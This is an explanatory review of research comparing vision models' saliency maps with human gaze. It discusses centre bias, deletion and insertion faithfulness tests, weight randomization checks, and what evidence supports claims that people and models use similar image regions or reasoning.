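The centre prior agrees well with gaze but does worse than a random order on the deletion test, because this network relies on the right side of the picture.

Studies often use a random map as the baseline. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), for example, reports a deletion score of 0.081 for Grad-CAM and 0.211 for random deletion on a network that recognizes Bangla sign language. The insertion scores were 0.888 for Grad-CAM and 0.605 for the random baseline.

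A centre-only map is a stricter baseline than a random one. Ayyar and colleagues deleted the most relevant parts of each image first, then the least relevant parts first, and scored each map by the difference between the two results. On ImageNet photographs, the random map scored 0.02, the centre-only map 1.26 and the best explanation method 8.69. The centre-only map scored about 14 percent as high as the best method on ImageNet and on the pictures of Mexican buildings, but only 4 percent as high on a set of pictures with several objects. The centre therefore affects this test too, though far less than the AUC against gaze. The weakest of their seven methods scored barely above the centre-only map on ImageNet and below it on the other two sets.

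### Faults of these tests, and a check on the weights

The result of a deletion test depends on what replaces the deleted parts of the image. Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 explanation methods on a ResNet-50 and found that the choice of replacement changed which methods ranked highest.

They proved that the best map depends on how the test changes the pixels, even in a linear model, f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b. Setting pixel i to zero changes the output by −wᵢxᵢ, so the best map for this test multiplies each weight by the pixel's value. Adding random noise to the pixel changes the output by wᵢ times the noise, so the best map for that test depends on the weights alone. A black pixel with a large weight matters in the second test but not in the first, because its value is already zero.

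Insertion gives more stable rankings, but Picard and colleagues found that 80 percent of its score comes from pictures very unlike those the network was trained on. A high score may mean only that a map quickly makes an unusual picture look normal. None of the existing fill-ins they tested removed the information well without also making the picture unusual.

Picard and colleagues describe another check, in which researchers replace the network's trained weights with random values layer by layer, make a new map after each step and compare it with the original. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned. A method that simply traces edges would fail this check, even if its maps looked sensible.

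Weight randomization could also help find the source of centre bias. If a network with random weights still produces central maps, some of the central emphasis probably comes from the network's design, the explanation method or the image, rather than from training. Passing this check doesn't prove that a map is faithful, because a map can change with the weights and still mark the wrong regions.

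### Do the same methods win on gaze and faithfulness?

FovEx (Panda, Vilas and colleagues, 2024) is an explanation method that imitates how the human eye sees detail in only a small area. It blurs a picture except for one sharp spot and moves the spot to wherever it most improves the network's classification. It repeats this several times and sums the spots to produce its explanation map.

They compared it with five other methods on a vision transformer, using 5,000 ImageNet pictures that the model had classified correctly. Besides deletion and insertion, they measured the average drop in confidence when the model saw only the highlighted regions. The gaze scores are based on people freely viewing the MIT1003 photographs. The scores are printed legibly in a shorter paper, *Human-inspired Explanations for Vision Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Panda, Tiezzi and colleagues,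 2024).

| Method | Gaze, NSS | Gaze, AUC | Average drop, % (lower is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FovEx | 0.72 | 0.70 | 14.0 | 0.240 | 0.840 |
| RISE | 0.63 | 0.64 | 15.7 | 0.158 | 0.782 |
| Meaningful perturbation | 0.62 | 0.67 | 29.8 | 0.200 | 0.674 |
| GAE | 0.41 | 0.69 | 86.2 | 0.172 | 0.806 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.24 | 0.56 | 40.1 | 0.157 | 0.818 |
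| Class embedding | 0.12 | 0.53 | 34.9 | 0.155 | 0.817 |

RISE and meaningful perturbation also work by altering the picture, while GAE and class embedding use the transformer's internal values.

FovEx ranked first on gaze, average drop and insertion, but last on deletion. With all scores oriented so that higher is better, the rank correlation between NSS and faithfulness is 0.77 for average drop, −0.03 for insertion and −0.83 for deletion. Six methods are too few for reliable correlations, but whether human-like maps seem more faithful clearly depends on the test. Panda and colleagues attribute the poor deletion score to the fact that FovEx searches for regions that are enough to keep the classification, and removing those regions need not destroy it.

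The tests can also give contradictory results for a single method. On a ResNet-50, meaningful perturbation had the best deletion score, but it did worse on insertion and average drop than a Grad-CAM map for a randomly chosen class.

Panda and colleagues see the gaze result as evidence that FovEx can close the interpretation gap between people and machines, but they report no score for a centre-only map. On MIT300, a central Gaussian reached an NSS of 0.92 and an AUC of 0.78, both higher than FovEx's scores. FovEx was tested on different photographs, so this comparison suggests only that a centre-only map might also beat it on those. The model and the people also had different tasks, since the model was classifying the images and the people were looking at them freely.

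Ayyar and colleagues' data show a similar split. On the pictures with several objects, AttnLRP, which traces the output back through the transformer, had the best deletion score but the lowest AUC against human attention, 0.494, which is about chance. Its Pearson correlation with the same human maps was 0.673, almost the highest of the seven methods. How well it appears to agree with people therefore depends on the measure.

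### Using human gaze as the explanation

Liu and colleagues tested the link more directly by applying deletion and insertion tests to human attention maps, treating them as explanations of the network. For two image classifiers, these maps were less faithful than Grad-CAM maps. Gaze recorded while people explained why a picture belonged to its class was more faithful than gaze recorded while they named the class.

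The human maps were more faithful than those from existing explanation methods in most comparisons for two networks that locate vehicles in driving scenes. Liu and colleagues suggest that people and these networks use similar information, which the explanation methods fail to capture. Scoring a centre-only map in the same way would help test this, because vehicles ahead of the camera are often near the middle of the frame.

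The researchers then learned eight numbers to adjust how the explanation maps combine a network's internal signals, aiming to make the maps more like human attention. The maps became more human-like for both the vehicle detectors and the classifiers. They also became more faithful to the detectors on most measures, but usually slightly less faithful to the classifiers. Choosing explanation methods by gaze agreement can therefore favour maps that misrepresent the model.

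Agreement also predicted faithfulness poorly on individual pictures. For the vehicle detectors, the correlation between a map's similarity to human attention and its insertion score was 0.09 for one network and 0.18 for the other, so agreement explained at most about 3 percent of the variation in insertion scores. The correlations with deletion scores were close to zero for both networks.

### Training a model to agree with people

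Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, trained a vision transformer to attend more like people. The training used 10,000 human attention maps, recorded with a mouse instead of an eye tracker, and changed only the attention weights, about a third of the model's parameters. It minimized

L = D + λ · KL

where KL measures how far the model's attention rollout is from the human map, and λ is 1. D measures how far the model's final summary token has moved from its original value.

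Agreement with human gaze rose on all five measures, including Pearson correlation, NSS and AUC. Accuracy stayed the same on ordinary, distorted and unusual pictures, partly because D kept the summary token close to its original value during training and the classifier that uses this token was frozen.

Knights also measured three human biases. The first two rows give the difference in attention density between the two kinds of object:

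| Measure | People | Original model | Trained on shuffled maps | Trained on matching maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animate minus inanimate objects | 0.077 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Small minus large objects | 0.030 | −0.007 | 0.000 | 0.009 |
| Entropy, bits | 14.99 | 15.42 | 15.41 | 15.38 |

Training reversed the model's slight preference for large objects, which closed about two fifths of the original gap between the model and human viewers on that measure. It also strengthened the preference for people and animals and made attention a little more concentrated, but these changes closed only about a seventh and a tenth of their respective gaps. A uniform map would have an entropy of 15.61 bits, so the model's attention effectively covered 87 percent of the picture before training and 85 percent after, compared with 65 percent for human viewers.

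Knights lists central bias among the known human biases but does not measure whether training induced it. The shuffled maps offer a clue because they pair each picture with the human map for a different picture. They can therefore teach the model little beyond where people look on average, which is mostly the middle. These maps produced between a quarter and a half of each shift in the table. The matching maps produced larger shifts and better agreement with people, so the model must also have learned something about individual pictures. Comparing each model's average map with a centre prior would show how much central bias it acquired.

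The unchanged accuracy makes the result harder to interpret as a gain in understanding. Training moved the attention map towards human gaze while keeping the model's final representation nearly unchanged. The model may now reach the same answers by attending to different regions, or the attention map may never have affected its answers much. Ayyar and colleagues mention earlier findings that shuffling attention weights often leaves a model's predictions unchanged. Knights did not report deletion or insertion tests, which could help distinguish the two possibilities.

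*Saliency-R1* (2026) includes such a test for a vision-language model trained with a reward for well-aligned explanation maps. Adding noise to the foreground reduced the trained model's accuracy more than the original model's, and adding noise to the background reduced it less. Training had therefore changed which parts of the picture the model depended on, as well as its maps.

Knights also tried the procedure on a ResNet-50, using Grad-CAM maps. Pearson correlation with human attention fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and accuracy from 80.3 to 68.7 percent. Knights attributes the failure to convolutional networks having no separate attention weights. This was a single attempt with different training settings, so better settings might have worked.

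### Can people and the model use the regions?

In the Dresden group's follow-up, *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues tested the selected regions by having people and the network classify them. They blacked out all but 5 percent of each of the 60 photographs from the earlier comparison, choosing the visible part by deliberate looking, drawing, Grad-CAM or XRAI, which scores whole image segments instead of a coarse grid.

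In their stricter experiment, 24 people saw a label and then a segment, and decided whether the two matched. Wrong labels always came from the same kind of picture, such as "wheat field" for a desert. The same ResNet-152 that supplied the explanation maps classified each segment, and it was counted as successful if the right category was among its top five.

| Source of the segment | People's errors, %: objects | Rooms | Landscapes | Network's successes, %: objects | Rooms | Landscapes |
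|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate looking | 4.0 | 6.2 | 12.9 | 35 | 0 | 5 |
| Drawing | 4.2 | 9.0 | 10.4 | 80 | 0 | 15 |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0 | 6.0 | 15.0 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| XRAI | 7.5 | 16.2 | 19.4 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

How well people did with Grad-CAM's segments didn't match the agreement scores from the earlier study. Grad-CAM had overlapped most with the human maps on objects, but people found its segments hardest to use there. It often marked the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill and missed the more informative top. On landscapes, the overlap had been low, but people did not do reliably worse with Grad-CAM segments than with human ones. When many patches of sand are equally informative, two maps can mark different patches that are equally useful.

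For landscapes, people did not make reliably more errors with the gaze segments than with drawings. If their gaze had drifted to an empty centre, as suspected earlier, the gaze segments would have contained mostly uninformative ground, and people should have struggled with them. The gaze maps may still have a central bias, but the areas people looked at most contained enough information to identify the scene.

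For the network, drawings of objects worked far better than either gaze or its own Grad-CAM maps. Müller and colleagues suspect that the gaze segments failed because they were scattered blobs with sharp edges, which people, unlike the network, could ignore. They did not test this with smoother segments.

The black mask has the fault that Picard and colleagues describe, since the network had not been trained on pictures that were 95 percent black. Segment size also matters. On pictures of rooms, the network failed with every segment that covered 5 percent of the picture, but succeeded about 90 percent of the time when XRAI segments covered more than 30 percent. People also judged only a single label, while the network chose among 365 categories. The results are therefore better for comparing kinds of segment than for comparing people with the network.

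### The same place but different features

Correcting for the centre changes how much credit a map gets for each location, but it can't show what the model extracted there. Suppose one system recognizes an elephant by its outline and another by the texture of its skin. Both maps mark the elephant, and both could match human gaze perfectly. The concern is realistic, since Knights cites evidence that convolutional networks tend to rely on texture and people on shape.

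A map can also fail to explain why the model chose one answer over another. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and finds that existing faithfulness measures mostly address the first question. The dog's face could be important for both breeds, so a map that marks the face does not answer the second.

Human gaze is an incomplete record too. Since people can recognize a scene before they move their eyes, many recorded fixations may come after the decision. People also use information from the edge of vision without fixating on it. Müller and colleagues add that in the study where people ranked image segments and neglected context, a second group recognized the scene from fewer segments when a network had chosen the order than when people had.

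The argument limits what agreement can prove, but gaze could still help researchers find mistakes. If a network relies on a watermark in the corner, its map should differ from human gaze, and researchers could notice the problem from the low score. Müller and colleagues cite a study in which explanation maps helped people detect a network's biases, though not understand its failures. Those people judged the maps themselves, so the study doesn't test whether the same biases could be detected from a gaze score.

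The evidence in this and earlier sections suggests that a low score is only weak evidence of a problem with the model. Scoring against gaze would probably have flagged the network that classified an off-centre fish from its background. But it would also have flagged Grad-CAM maps of landscapes, even though people could use the segments from those maps about as well as human ones. A low score can mean that the model used unsuitable regions, that the map misrepresents the model, or that people looked at unhelpful places. Centre bias adds false alarms when the relevant object is near the edge, and it can hide a model's use of an irrelevant cue in the middle.

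The alarm also misses irrelevant features that lie on the right object, such as a texture that happens to occur with the category in the training pictures. Methods that name features can do better. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) explains a model's behaviour through sets of concepts and checks whether each concept is relevant. CLIP had the largest share of plausible explanations. The older network VGG had the smallest and relied more often on spurious concepts.

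Gaze scores are therefore most useful for choosing which pictures to inspect. To confirm that a model relied on a suspect region, researchers need to change that region and see whether the model's answer changes. They should also change other regions of the same size and distance from the centre, in case any such change would alter the answer.

### What different claims require

The most modest claim is that a map resembles human gaze on a particular picture. Supporting it requires a correction for centre bias, gaze from a suitable task, a human ceiling and maps with comparable blur. The map should also match gaze on its own picture better than gaze on other pictures. This claim doesn't require a test of faithfulness, because it is only about the map.

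To claim that people and the model use the same regions, researchers must show that the map is faithful to the model. The map should score better than a centre-only map on deletion and insertion tests, the results should be similar across several ways of filling in missing pixels, and the map should change when the model's weights are randomized. Researchers also need evidence that people use the regions they look at. The Dresden design provides some of this evidence by showing people and the model the same segments, but the segments should vary in size, and both should choose from the same answers.

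Supporting the claim that people and the model reason alike requires experiments that keep the location fixed and change the image content there. For example, researchers could keep an elephant's outline but replace its skin with another texture, then compare how people's and the model's answers change. They could also compare mistakes and test which features make each choose one category over a similar one. Similar responses across many such changes would be evidence of similar reasoning, even if the model's explanation maps looked nothing like human gaze.
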